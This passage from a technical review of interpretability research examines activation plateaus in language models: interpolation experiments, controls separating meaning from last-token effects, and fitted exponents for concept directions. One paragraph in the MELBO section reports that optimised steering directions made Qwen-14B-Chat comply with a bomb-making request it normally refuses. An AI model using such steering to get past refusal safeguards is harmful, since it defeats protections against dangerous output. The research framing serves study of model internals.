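In an appendix, Janiak and colleagues report a larger analysis of Qwen2-0.5B. They sorted pairs by their steepest slope and examined the two extremes. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. The researchers present this as quantitative evidence that stable regions are related to semantic similarity.

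The examples suggest a different conclusion, because the passages in two of the pairs with nearly straight curves have little in common except how they end. In one pair, "my things are all over Uncle Doc's house," and "Paulvitch hastened back to his quarters," both end in a comma. The other pair consists of a passage ending in "The sale of big furniture barely paid the" and one in which a character named Oak strikes up a tune, and both end in "the".

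The last token matters so much because of how the experiment is designed. After only one layer, the activation at the last position mainly reflects the last token, plus some information from earlier tokens added by a single attention block. The later layers still attend to the earlier tokens of prompt A, so at α = 1 the model processes something close to prompt A's first nine tokens followed by prompt B's last token, with very little information about prompt B's subject. If both prompts end in a comma, this input is nearly the same as prompt A, so the output should change little.

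The result for steep curves is less informative, because two random passages usually end in different tokens anyway. In most of the examples in the appendix, one passage ends in a line break and the other doesn't. Many of these line breaks come from the layout of the books, such as one in the middle of a sentence, right after "it falls into a fatal". A transition between a line break and an ordinary word may reflect the format of the text or what usually follows a line break, so it isn't good evidence of a semantic boundary.

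The curve between "mist" and "dust" is nearly straight, so the results don't show that every token has its own plateau. The model's predictions could explain both this pair and the appendix results. In the same context, "mist" and "dust" allow similar continuations, and replacing one comma with another barely changes the prediction. This explanation relies on the same rescaled curves, so it remains a hypothesis until someone compares the absolute distances.

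### Larger Qwen2 models and Gemma

In the larger Qwen2 models, Janiak and colleagues found a smaller difference between similar and dissimilar prompts. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts. A comment in the online discussion of the paper proposes that, during training, outputs within each region become more alike, perhaps because the model learns to correct errors, and existing regions split as the model picks up on subtler differences between prompts.

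If so, a large model might separate "mist" from "dust" because dust settles on books and mist doesn't. If this counts as a finer semantic distinction, then so would almost any transition between two words, since few words are interchangeable everywhere. To test the claim, researchers would have to decide in advance which differences in meaning should produce a transition.

The paper also mentions similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma", but does not explain the exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did later measure plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations.

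*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models differ in how much their activations depend on individual tokens. The researchers divided the activation spaces of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into as many as 32,000 overlapping clusters, fitted to 100 million activations from about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for films of various genres. With more clusters, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's remained broad.

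Shafran and colleagues suggest that architectural differences, such as normalisation and attention design, may contribute. Their clusters show where activations are common, not where the output is insensitive to changes, so the clusters can't explain the Gemma exception. They are still some evidence that results about tokens and meaning in one model family may not carry over to another.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

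Meaning, the next token and the last token often change together in ordinary text. The table shows what each explanation predicts for pairs in which they don't.

| Pair | If plateaus follow meaning | If they follow the next token | If they follow the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in two senses, same next token | Transition | No transition | No transition |
| Synonyms, different next tokens | No transition | Transition | Transition |
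| Synonyms, same next token | No transition | No transition | Transition |
| Translations | No transition | Transition | Transition |

For the first control, an experimenter could use "She fished from the muddy bank" and "She withdrew the cash from the bank", after checking that the model predicts a full stop after both. The first layer would be a poor place to interpolate, because later attention blocks can still use words such as "fished" to recompute the sense of "bank".

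Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) provide evidence of this in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They replaced an ambiguous word's activation in one sentence with its activation from another sentence, where the word had a different sense. They then counted how many of the model's top ten predictions matched those for the sentence the activation came from. The table gives the ranges over both directions of the swap and two kinds of ambiguous word.

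| Model | Swap in early layers | Swap in middle layers | Swap in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.34–0.41 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.93–0.95 |

The researchers required only that the original predictions overlap by less than 0.4, so a swap in the early layers may have changed very little. The high values for late layers are less surprising, because few layers remain to undo the swap. The middle layers look like the best place for an interpolation test, because the activation there already carries much of the meaning and many layers still follow.

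The experiment doesn't test for plateaus, because Scott and colleagues replaced whole activations and tried no points between the original and the replacement. They also chose only pairs with clearly different predictions, so the word's sense and the predicted next token changed together. The control in the table would require selecting the pairs again. Word order matters as well, because these models process text from left to right. In one of their examples, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the activation at "bank" is therefore the same in both sentences.

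Synonyms with different continuations are easier to find. "She had always been fond" leads to "of", while "She had always been keen" leads to "on". If plateaus follow meaning, the curve between them should show no transition, and the output should change little overall. The second condition is hard to meet when measuring the final activation, because it has to produce different predictions for the two prompts. Measuring in a middle layer as well would show whether the prompts' activations converge before the model predicts the next word.

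The follow-up by Shinkle and Heimersheim lacks this control. Their example pair, "The house was big" and "The house was in", again differs in both the last token and the likely continuation. They study how layers produce plateaus and treat the link to semantic boundaries as a possibility.

A reader's comment on Janiak and colleagues' results suggests another useful pair of prompts. One is "The German physicist with the wacky hair is called", and the other asks for the person who first proposed general relativity and ends in "by". Both lead to "Albert Einstein" but end in different tokens, so a shared plateau would be evidence against the last-token explanation. It couldn't separate meaning from prediction, because both prompts refer to the same person. The test would also need to use a later layer, since at an early one it would in effect replace "called" with "by" and have the model continue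 "The German physicist with the wacky hair is by".

Translations raise the same difficulty, since the model would have to continue an English sentence using the activation from a French one. The choice of layer matters here too, because sentences and their translations have similar activations in the inner layers of multilingual models and are most similar in the middle layers. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, explain this by assuming that languages share an abstract structure but differ on the surface. They trained transformers on artificial languages whose grammars shared upper-level rules but differed in lower-level ones, and the results agreed well with the theory's predictions.

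After the first layer, a transition between translations might therefore show only that the words look different. A transition in the middle layers would be more informative, but it could still reflect language rather than meaning, since Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. An experimenter would need to compare translated pairs with unrelated pairs in the same two languages. If plateaus reflect meaning as well as language, the translated pairs should have weaker transitions than the unrelated pairs.

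## GPT-2 Large: how layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim studied which parts of GPT-2 Large produce plateaus. This is the 36-layer model in which sign changes of MLP units become denser at a transition. Their evidence is essentially two pairs of prompts, one with a transition and one with a nearly straight curve, with no averages over many pairs. The experiments show how a plateau can arise in this model, but not how often it arises this way.

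The interpolation moves from the first activation to the second by rotating the direction and changing the length, both at a steady rate. The blended activation therefore never becomes unusually short, as it can on a straight path, so such shortening can't cause the jump in the middle.

### More layers, sharper transitions

Shinkle and Heimersheim varied the distance between the layer where they interpolate and the layer where they measure the effect, in three ways:

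- They interpolated early and measured at every later layer. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the transition.
- They always measured at the last layer and interpolated at different depths. The earlier they interpolated, the flatter the plateaus were.
- They kept the number of layers in between fixed and moved the whole window through the model. Plateaus appeared even late in the model, but early layers sharpened them more.

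The first version is the cleanest because the path stays the same. Changing the interpolation layer also changes the two activations at the path's endpoints, since activations from later layers contain more information about the context and the next-token prediction.

Janiak and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in Qwen2-1.5B, which has 28 layers. When they interpolated after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still jumped clearly near the middle. The steepness of a curve therefore depends partly on how many layers the interpolated activations pass through, so pairs of prompts can be compared fairly only if the same layers are used for each.

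### Freezing attention and MLP blocks

To find out whether attention or MLP blocks create the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one type at a time, replacing the block's output at each layer with its average over all interpolation steps. Frozen blocks added the same vector at every step, so any bend in the curve had to come from the other type. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves only a little, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely.

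Part of this result follows from the model's design. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so if both the attention and MLP blocks were frozen, the final activation would be the blended activation plus a constant, which can't produce a plateau. With only the MLP blocks frozen, any plateau would have to come from attention, and none appeared in the experiment.

Attention could have done so, because it uses a softmax to divide its weight among token positions according to their scores. If two positions compete and the difference between their scores rises steadily from −10 to 10 along the path, the position favoured at the start still has 99.3% of the weight a quarter of the way along. The weights are equal halfway along, and at three quarters the other position has 99.3%. Shinkle produced a similar plateau-like curve with specially chosen vectors. Attention might contribute more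 in longer prompts, since a prompt as short as "The house was big" has few positions to divide the weight among.

### Removing LayerNorm

In GPT-2, each MLP block first applies LayerNorm, which rescales the activation x:

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation's entries, and γ and β are learned vectors that the model applies entry by entry. Dividing by σ makes the operation nonlinear and could help create a transition. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activations became shorter around the transition. A sideways move of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6° but a vector of length 5 by about 11°, so after rescaling, the move has a larger effect on the shorter vector.

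They repeated the interpolation on a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had made for *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear apart from an added constant. Removing every LayerNorm at once would have ruined the model, so they removed the LayerNorms one by one and continued training in between, for 600 steps in total. On held-out web text, the resulting model's loss was 2.638, compared with 2.624 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same extra training. The model without LayerNorm therefore typically gave the correct next token about 1.4% less probability.

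The interpolation curves were almost the same as before, but the transitions were slightly less sharp. GPT-2 Large can therefore produce plateaus without LayerNorm. LayerNorm may still contribute to them in the original model, because other components may have taken over its role during the extra training. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start might also work differently.

### Where the MLP blocks are most sensitive

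At every interpolation step, Shinkle and Heimersheim computed ||J||, the size of the Jacobian of each MLP block's output with respect to its input. They also measured how far the activations in later layers moved from one step to the next, which shows any movement that relative distance would hide. Both quantities peaked at the transition.

The peaks in ||J|| were wide in early layers and narrower in deeper ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim expected this, because each layer pulls the blended activations towards the two ends. By the deep layers, only a few are still where the MLP block is highly sensitive.

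Because ||J|| covers all directions, some of the peak may come from directions other than that of the path. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the step direction, which would directly measure sensitivity along the path.

They explain plateaus as the combined effect of many mild distortions. Each MLP block is somewhat more sensitive in one part of the path, and these sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer.

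### Repeating a mild distortion

A function with one input shows how this works. Let −1 and 1 stand for the two original activations, and let every layer apply

g(x) = tanh(2x)/tanh(2).

This function leaves −1, 0 and 1 unchanged. Its slope is about 2.07 at 0 and 0.15 at either end, so it stretches the middle and compresses the ends. The table shows the effect of several layers applying it in turn. The last two columns give the share of the output's total change from −1 to 1 completed at two points on the path.

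| Layers | Slope at 0 | Slope at −1 and 1 | Change completed at 25% of the path | Change completed at 45% of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.15 | 10.5% | 39.8% |
| 2 | 4.30 | 0.021 | 2.4% | 29.9% |
| 3 | 8.93 | 0.0031 | 0.4% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 38 | 0.00007 | 0.008% | 0.7% |

The slope after several layers is the product of each layer's slope at the value it receives. An input of 0 stays at 0, so its slope after five layers is 2.07⁵ ≈ 38. An input of −0.1 moves to −0.20, −0.40, −0.69, −0.91 and then −0.99. Five layers therefore produce two plateaus with a sharp transition between them, even though a single layer bends the curve only mildly.

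This arithmetic is the same whether the ends represent two categories, two synonyms, or a comma and a line break. The transition lies at 0 because g pushes every other point away from it. In a real model, training determines where the transitions lie, and they might match differences in meaning, changes in the predicted token or something else. Knowing that MLP blocks build the plateaus therefore isn't enough to determine what the plateaus represent.

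Real layers also apply different functions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven major open models, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. If one layer applied g and the next reversed it, the curve would be straight again. Plateaus can build up only if the layers, on balance, stretch the same part of the path.

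### Is the result obvious?

A reader objected that nonlinearity must obviously be responsible for plateaus. The reader described each layer as folding the space and stretching it at the crease, with many MLP blocks together acting as a compound filter. The reader also argued that attention could not be the source, because it only rotates its inputs and measures how well they align.

The objection is right that plateaus need nonlinearity, since a linear network would turn a steady path into a steady change in output. But nonlinearity alone doesn't produce them. The randomly initialised models that Janiak and colleagues tested contained the same nonlinear functions as the trained ones, yet their curves were nearly straight. Even in the trained GPT-2 Large, one of the two prompt pairs had no transition.

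The claim about attention is also wrong, because the softmax is nonlinear and can create plateaus by itself. The freezing experiment was needed to find out which of two plausible sources produces the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The objection also doesn't explain why the layers stretch the same part of the path, or what determines its location.

### Newer models

Finlayson and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They also report that the MLP blocks appear to be the main source of the effect. To isolate these blocks, they removed the context from some experiments, leaving only a beginning-of-text marker.

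They also confirmed that the effect builds up over several layers. They moved around circles passing through two activations and measured speed, the rate at which the output changes. They did this for natural activations, for synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and for synthetic ones made by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations. With a single layer, the speed curves for natural and synthetic activations did not differ significantly. With several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama, speed peaked between two natural activations but generally not between two synthetic ones.

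In a test with 128 natural pairs, this peak was higher for a randomly chosen natural pair than for a randomly chosen synthetic pair 94% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six newer models. They relied on the finding about layers when they chose to alter activations at an early layer and measure the effect at the second-to-last. They didn't repeat the freezing experiment. Repeating the LayerNorm experiment on a newer model would first require removing that model's normalisation, which Baroni and colleagues did only for GPT-2 models.

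### Category boundaries or gaps in the training data

Shinkle and Heimersheim consider it possible that transitions correspond to some kind of semantic boundary, but qualify the idea with "if it is true". As support, they cite the finding that image classifiers magnify areas near decision boundaries. They also suggest, based on results from Novak and colleagues (2018), that a transition may instead mark where the path leaves the kind of activations that occurred in training.

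Novak and colleagues trained a network on MNIST until it classified every training digit correctly. They then measured the sensitivity of its output probabilities along three kinds of ellipse in image space. One kind passed through three training digits of different classes, another through three of the same class, and the third through random points. Sensitivity dropped sharply near the training digits but stayed uniform along the random ellipses. Between training digits, sensitivity was higher when the digits belonged to different classes.

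The last result could reflect the change of class or the move away from the data. Novak and colleagues point out that a mixture of two different digits looks less like a real digit than a mixture of two examples of the same digit, so their ellipses can't separate the two effects. Because they measured probabilities, saturation may explain some of the drop in sensitivity, but the density of edges between linear pieces followed the same pattern.

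Another of their experiments suggests that distance from the data isn't the whole explanation. They trained pairs of networks on the same CIFAR-10 images, one with correct labels and one with random labels. Both networks in each pair fitted their training labels perfectly, but the one trained on random labels was more sensitive at test images. Since the images were the same, the labels must have affected the sensitivity. Saturation may again account for part of the difference.

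In trained classifiers, moving away from the data often means approaching a decision boundary, and Humayun and colleagues found that edges gather at these boundaries late in training. Patel and Montúfar's theory links the loss of edges near training data to the network's optimisation, so low sensitivity there does not have to depend on where people would draw category boundaries.

For language models, the two interpretations make different predictions:

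| Path between two natural activations | If transitions mark category boundaries | If they mark gaps in familiar activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning at both ends, unfamiliar activations in between | No transition | Transition |
| Different meanings at the ends, familiar activations all the way | Transition | No transition |

The usual interpolation between unrelated prompts tests neither case, because the meaning changes and the path probably also leaves the familiar activations. The nearly straight curve between "mist" and "dust" is also inconclusive, because the path is probably so short that there is little room for a gap.

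Finlayson and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the training-data interpretation, in which unfamiliarity alone creates a transition. Synthetic activations are unfamiliar to the model, yet they too lay in regions of low speed, and the paths between them generally had no peak. But the layers might instead pull each activation towards nearby natural ones, with a transition where the pulls in two directions balance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest a similar mechanism, in which natural activations occupy a lower-dimensional surface and the model moves slightly displaced activations back onto it. The category interpretation also fits the peaks between natural pairs, because two random pieces of text almost always differ in meaning.

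A more direct test would change the meaning while keeping the path close to natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week, and they fitted a smooth curve through them. They then moved from one day to another along this curve and also in a straight line, using 50 points on each path.

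Along the curve, probability shifted steadily through the days in between. On the straight path, which left the natural activations, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. The difference between the paths supports the training-data interpretation.

This result is still weak evidence about plateaus. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, so few layers remained to sharpen a transition. Wurgaft and colleagues also averaged over 16 prompts, which can make sharp transitions at different places look like a smooth change. They measured probabilities, and the points on the curve between two averages need not be natural activations.

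A stronger version of the experiment would start at an early layer, measure a late hidden layer and plot each prompt separately. An experimenter could check whether the path stays close to normal activations by comparing each point with a large collection of activations from real text. They could run the same check on paths between paraphrases whose activations lie far apart. If the transition between two paraphrases coincides with a gap in the collection, that would support the training-data interpretation, particularly if the model predicts the same next token for both.

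## Six language models: concept directions against mixtures

Under the error-correction hypothesis, a language model corrects each feature separately, so concepts should shape the edges of its plateaus. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by comparing moves towards a single concept with moves split between two. Suppose a change in any feature has no effect until it passes a threshold. A move split evenly between two perpendicular feature directions changes each feature only 71% (1/√2) as much as a move of the same length along one of them, so the mixed move should need to be longer to leave the plateau.

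They found this pattern in Gemma-2-9B, their main model, and in five others. The effect is small, since an even mixture of two concepts has to go only about 6% further than either concept alone.

### Directions for concepts

To get directions that plausibly represent concepts, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used contrastive directions. Each is the average difference between activations for two matched sets of prompts. For gender, one set contains "He ran home" and the other "She ran home". Subtracting one average from the other removes most of what the two sets share.

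Each of the 33 directions is based on 30 to 50 pairs of prompts, which a language model wrote and people checked. Fourteen directions represent concepts such as gender, wealth, age, honesty, sentiment and verb tense. Ten represent natural languages, using English prompts paired with their translations, and nine represent programming languages, using English prompts paired with equivalent code.

The method requires the two directions in a mixture to be perpendicular. If they overlap a lot, making them perpendicular changes one so much that it may no longer represent its concept. The researchers therefore kept only the 318 of 528 possible pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

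They also checked that a mixture still carries both concepts, by steering Gemma-2-9B as it continued "The other day I met someone who". Rotating the activation towards poverty produced a story about a poor man, and rotating it towards the female end of the gender direction produced one about a woman's earrings. Rotating it towards an equal mixture of the two produced a story about a homeless woman.

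### Finding the edge

For each pair of directions u and v, the measurement works as follows.

1. Take the last-token activations of 30 five-token texts from the web, at the second layer.
2. Rotate each activation towards u by an angle θ, keeping its length constant.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at layer 40, the second-to-last, has moved from its original value.
4. Take the median of these distances over the 30 texts.
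5. Increase θ until the median passes a threshold. This is the plateau-breaking angle for u.
6. Do the same for v and for mixtures cos φ · u + sin φ · v, where φ runs from 0° (all u) to 90° (all v).

The threshold for each pair is a fixed fraction of the smaller of two values, the largest median distance that u reaches alone and the largest that v reaches alone. The researchers first tried a single threshold for all pairs, but the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive ones passed it after very small rotations.

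The threshold plays the same role as the radius r in Nonaka's definition, so the breaking angles give the outline of a plateau for one choice of r. Because of the median, this outline describes a typical text, and the plateau around any particular activation may have a different shape.

### The exponent p

A rotation by θ moves an activation of length ||a|| sideways by ||a|| sin θ. Let θᵤ and θᵥ be the breaking angles for the two pure directions and θ the breaking angle for a mixture. The rescaled coordinates are

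x = sin θ cos φ / sin θᵤ and y = sin θ sin φ / sin θᵥ.

Here x is the mixture's movement along u, as a fraction of the movement that breaks the plateau along u alone, and y is the same for v. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the points (x, y) with the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

For every p, the curve passes through (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two pure directions. At p = 2 it is a quarter of a circle, so a mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled distance as a pure direction. Above 2 it bulges outwards, so a mixture must go further to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, the curve approaches two sides of a square. In that limit, u and v have separate thresholds, and the plateau breaks only when the movement along one of them is large enough on its own.

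For an even mixture, x and y are both 2^(−1/p), which gives a distance from the origin of

√(x² + y²) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

This is 1 at p = 2, 1.06 at p = 2.42 and 1.41 in the limit. Suppose wealth alone breaks the plateau at 20° and gender alone at 30°. An even mixture of the two would break it at 25.4° if p were 2, at 27.1° if p were 2.42 and at 37.3° if the thresholds were fully separate.

We would expect p to be 2 if the network gave concepts no special treatment. In a smooth network, a small move δ changes a later activation by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. The moves that produce a change of a given size form an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid can be much narrower in some directions than in others, but it can't have more perpendicular axes than the space has dimensions. Under superposition a model has more features than dimensions, so a response of this form can't be more sensitive to every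 feature than to mixtures of features. Being more sensitive to every feature requires p to be above 2.

The rescaling also removes a problem with the sensitive directions that Heimersheim and Mendel reported in GPT-2 small. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the model is simply more sensitive to directions in which its activations vary a lot. This difference in sensitivity changes θᵤ or θᵥ but leaves p at 2.

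### Candidate features and controls

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B. Besides contrastive directions, they tested two other kinds that may represent features:

- SAE latents, the 33 most active latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on this layer.
- MELBO directions, which an optimiser finds by looking for the largest effect on later activations.

They used three kinds as controls:

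- Random differences, which they made in the same way as contrastive directions but from randomly paired web texts.
- Random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere.
- Principal components, the perpendicular directions in which activations vary most.

The last column of the table converts the mean p into the extra distance an even mixture has to go.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance |
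|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

Contrastive directions and SAE latents are clearly separated from all three controls. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, because their interval starts barely above 2 and overlaps those of the controls. The intervals account for each direction appearing in many pairs, which makes the pairs less informative than the same number of independent pairs.

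The result for principal components helps to rule out variance as the explanation for a high p. If directions had a high p only because activations vary a lot along them, principal components should have the highest p, and they don't.

### What MELBO directions represent

MELBO ("mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") starts with a random vector of fixed length, adds it to the activations at an early layer, and adjusts it step by step to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Different starting vectors can lead to different solutions. The method needs no labels and can work with a single prompt.

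Some of the resulting directions have a recognisable meaning. In one experiment, MELBO produced 32 directions for Qwen-14B-Chat using a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses. Two directions made the model comply, and two others made it answer as if the question were about a game such as Minecraft. Most of the rest only changed the wording of the refusal, so a direction can have a large effect on later activations without changing the meaning of the response.

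The way MELBO selects directions may also raise p. If the optimiser converges on two separate peaks of sensitivity, the directions between them will tend to be less sensitive, which is roughly what a p above 2 measures. Contrastive directions do not have this bias because they are not chosen for their effect on later layers.

A higher p also doesn't necessarily mean that a direction steers a model more strongly. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* compares contrastive steering with MELBO and Power Steering, a relative of MELBO that needs less compute, on evaluations of risks from advanced AI. MELBO and Power Steering changed behaviour more strongly than contrastive directions did, although contrastive directions have the higher mean p in Gemma-2-9B.

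### Sensitivity measured without mixtures

Preliminary results from the same project, published in March 2026, covered only how soon each direction leaves the plateau. The experiments tested three contrasts (English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female) in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The starting points were ten prompts from one side of the contrast, such as English sentences, that had not been used to make the direction.

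Contrastive directions produced a response after much smaller rotations than random differences did. SAE latents mostly behaved like random differences, which seems to conflict with their p of 2.28 in the later experiment.

Both results can be true, because p doesn't depend on how sensitive the pure directions are. Two SAE latents could each need as large a rotation as a random difference, while a mixture of the two needs a slightly larger one. The experiments also chose latents differently. The March experiments mainly used the latents most active on each prompt, while the June experiment used those most active over a sample of 10,000 texts.

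The March work also provides some evidence about where the plateau's edge lies. In Qwen3-1.7B, rotating English activations towards Mandarin was most effective at about 20°, where about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. Later activations had also moved furthest at around that angle, and they began to respond at about the same rotation as the output text. The edge of the plateau therefore roughly matched a change a reader would notice. But this match comes from one contrast in one model, and the researchers mention that how well steering works varies with the prompt and the concept.

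### Turning away from the concepts

If p is high because the directions represent concepts, rotating them away from those concepts should lower it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the directions from 40 of the contrastive pairs, each towards a random perpendicular direction, using four sets of random directions. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

The high values therefore depend on where the directions point, not only on the fitting procedure. The test can't show that the contrastive directions are the best ones, because p might rise if they were turned in a way the researchers did not try.

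The result for contrastive directions also held in the two other models from the March work, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and in three new ones: Yi-1.5-9B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers varied the rest of the setup:

- They rotated activations at layers 5, 10 and 20, and at other token positions.
- They measured the response at layers 30 and 35.
- They replaced the distance between activations with cosine distance or with the KL divergence between next-token predictions.
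- They halved and doubled the threshold.
- They added the direction to the activation instead of rotating.
- They took the starting activations from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and computer code.

The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout, and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. These values correspond to an extra distance of 2% to 9% for an even mixture, so the effect is small but consistent. The main measurement is a distance between hidden activations, so saturation in the final softmax can't cause the effect.

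### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers also applied their method to a small artificial network whose features they knew. It has 1,024 hidden units and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features, so it has to handle them in superposition. Each input has two features set to 1 and the rest to 0, plus random noise, and the network's task is to remove the noise. Its weights are random, and the researchers adjusted only the overall scale of its input and output.

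For pairs of true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one network with 8,192 features, moves along each of two features left the plateau at lengths between 4.1 and 4.3. A move along an even mixture left it at 4.7, and a move in a random direction left it at 5.9. As the researchers turned the directions away from the true features, p fell towards 2, as it had in Gemma-2-9B.

Even with perfectly known features, a p between 3 and 3.4 means that an even mixture goes only 12% to 15% further, compared with the 6% in language models and the 41% for fully separate thresholds. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features had a p between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for contrastive directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore think their measurements in language models are probably lower limits for the true features.

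That argument relies on language models resembling the artificial network, which has only two layers and an unusual nonlinear function, tanh³. This function is nearly flat around zero, so an input of 0.1 produces an output of about 0.001, while an input of 1 produces 0.44. The network therefore suppresses small signals by design, and the experiment shows that p can detect such suppression. The researchers treat the experiment mainly as a check on their method and give little weight to the exact values.

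### Shared concepts or shared wording

The comparison between contrastive directions and random differences is the best evidence that meaning affects the shape of a plateau. Random differences are also averages of differences between natural activations, so they vary in the same overall way as natural activations do. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, random differences are unlike contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The mean p is 2.05 for random differences and 2.42 for contrastive directions.

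However, randomly paired texts have no consistent difference in meaning, wording or format, and any consistent difference between two sets of prompts might raise p. A better control would use pairs that always differ in the same meaningless way, for example with one prompt ending in a comma and the other in a line break. If directions from these pairs also had a p around 2.4, the result would be weak evidence that meaning matters.

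The choice of concepts makes this objection more serious. The 14 concepts other than languages can form at most 91 pairs, so at least 227 of the 318 pairs (71%) include a natural or programming language. A sentence and its translation have the same meaning but differ in their words, their last token and sometimes their script. A boundary between French and English therefore separates categories that people recognise, but not different meanings. The gender example is more informative, because "He ran home" and "She ran home" differ in meaning and end in the same word. A separate value of p for pairs among the 14 concepts would be better evidence about meaning.

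The fitted curve also leaves out any interaction between the two directions. If the response is an ordinary ellipse but the two concepts push later activations in slightly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.11, their effects partly cancel. The mixture then has to go 6% further to break the plateau, even though neither concept has a threshold. Reversing one of the directions makes the effects reinforce each other, so the mixture breaks the plateau 5% sooner.

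For gender or wealth, the choice of which end counts as positive is arbitrary, so over many pairs such interactions should lower p about as often as they raise it. They could still raise the mean, because p is not limited above 2 as it is below, but they should leave the median near 2. The median for contrastive directions is 2.30, which makes this explanation less likely. The explanation remains possible for the language directions, which all point away from English and might compete with one another. Fitting all four sign combinations for each pair would settle the question.

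### Directions with a high p and no apparent meaning

Researchers chose the 33 concepts in advance, so the experiment can't show whether plateaus have similar edges in directions that don't match a concept people would recognise. A next step would be to search for the directions with the highest p and see what they represent.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this and report that it doesn't seem to work. They found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features, and they tentatively conclude that a p above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures, so it is unclear how common such directions are. If they are common, concepts that people recognise account for only some of the directions in which the plateau's edge is unusually close.

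The mechanism is uncertain too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a process that moves displaced activations back towards natural ones, without correcting individual features. They argue that the difference in p would still indicate preferential treatment in either case. This is reasonable, but these alternative explanations make the result weaker evidence for computation in superposition.

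The June experiment also can't locate a semantic boundary. It starts from random excerpts of web text, and there is no particular angle at which such a text starts to be about wealth. The threshold marks a certain amount of change in later activations, whether or not the text's meaning has changed. Comparing the threshold with a semantic boundary requires moving activations between two known categories. Finlayson and colleagues, who cite this work as earlier evidence of stable regions, did this with refusals and with languages.

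## Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3: basins for refusal and for languages

In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues reported separate basins for complying and refusing responses, and for English, Chinese and Greek. They also found that almost any two natural activations lie in different basins, which makes the match between basins and these categories harder to interpret.

### The circular probe

Finlayson and colleagues rotate an activation x as in the rotated interpolation tests, but around the full circle, and run each point through a block of layers f, such as layers 16 to 19. To make the circle pass through the direction of a second activation, they rotate x in the plane that contains both. The outputs trace a closed curve, and the speed is how fast the output moves along it as x rotates.

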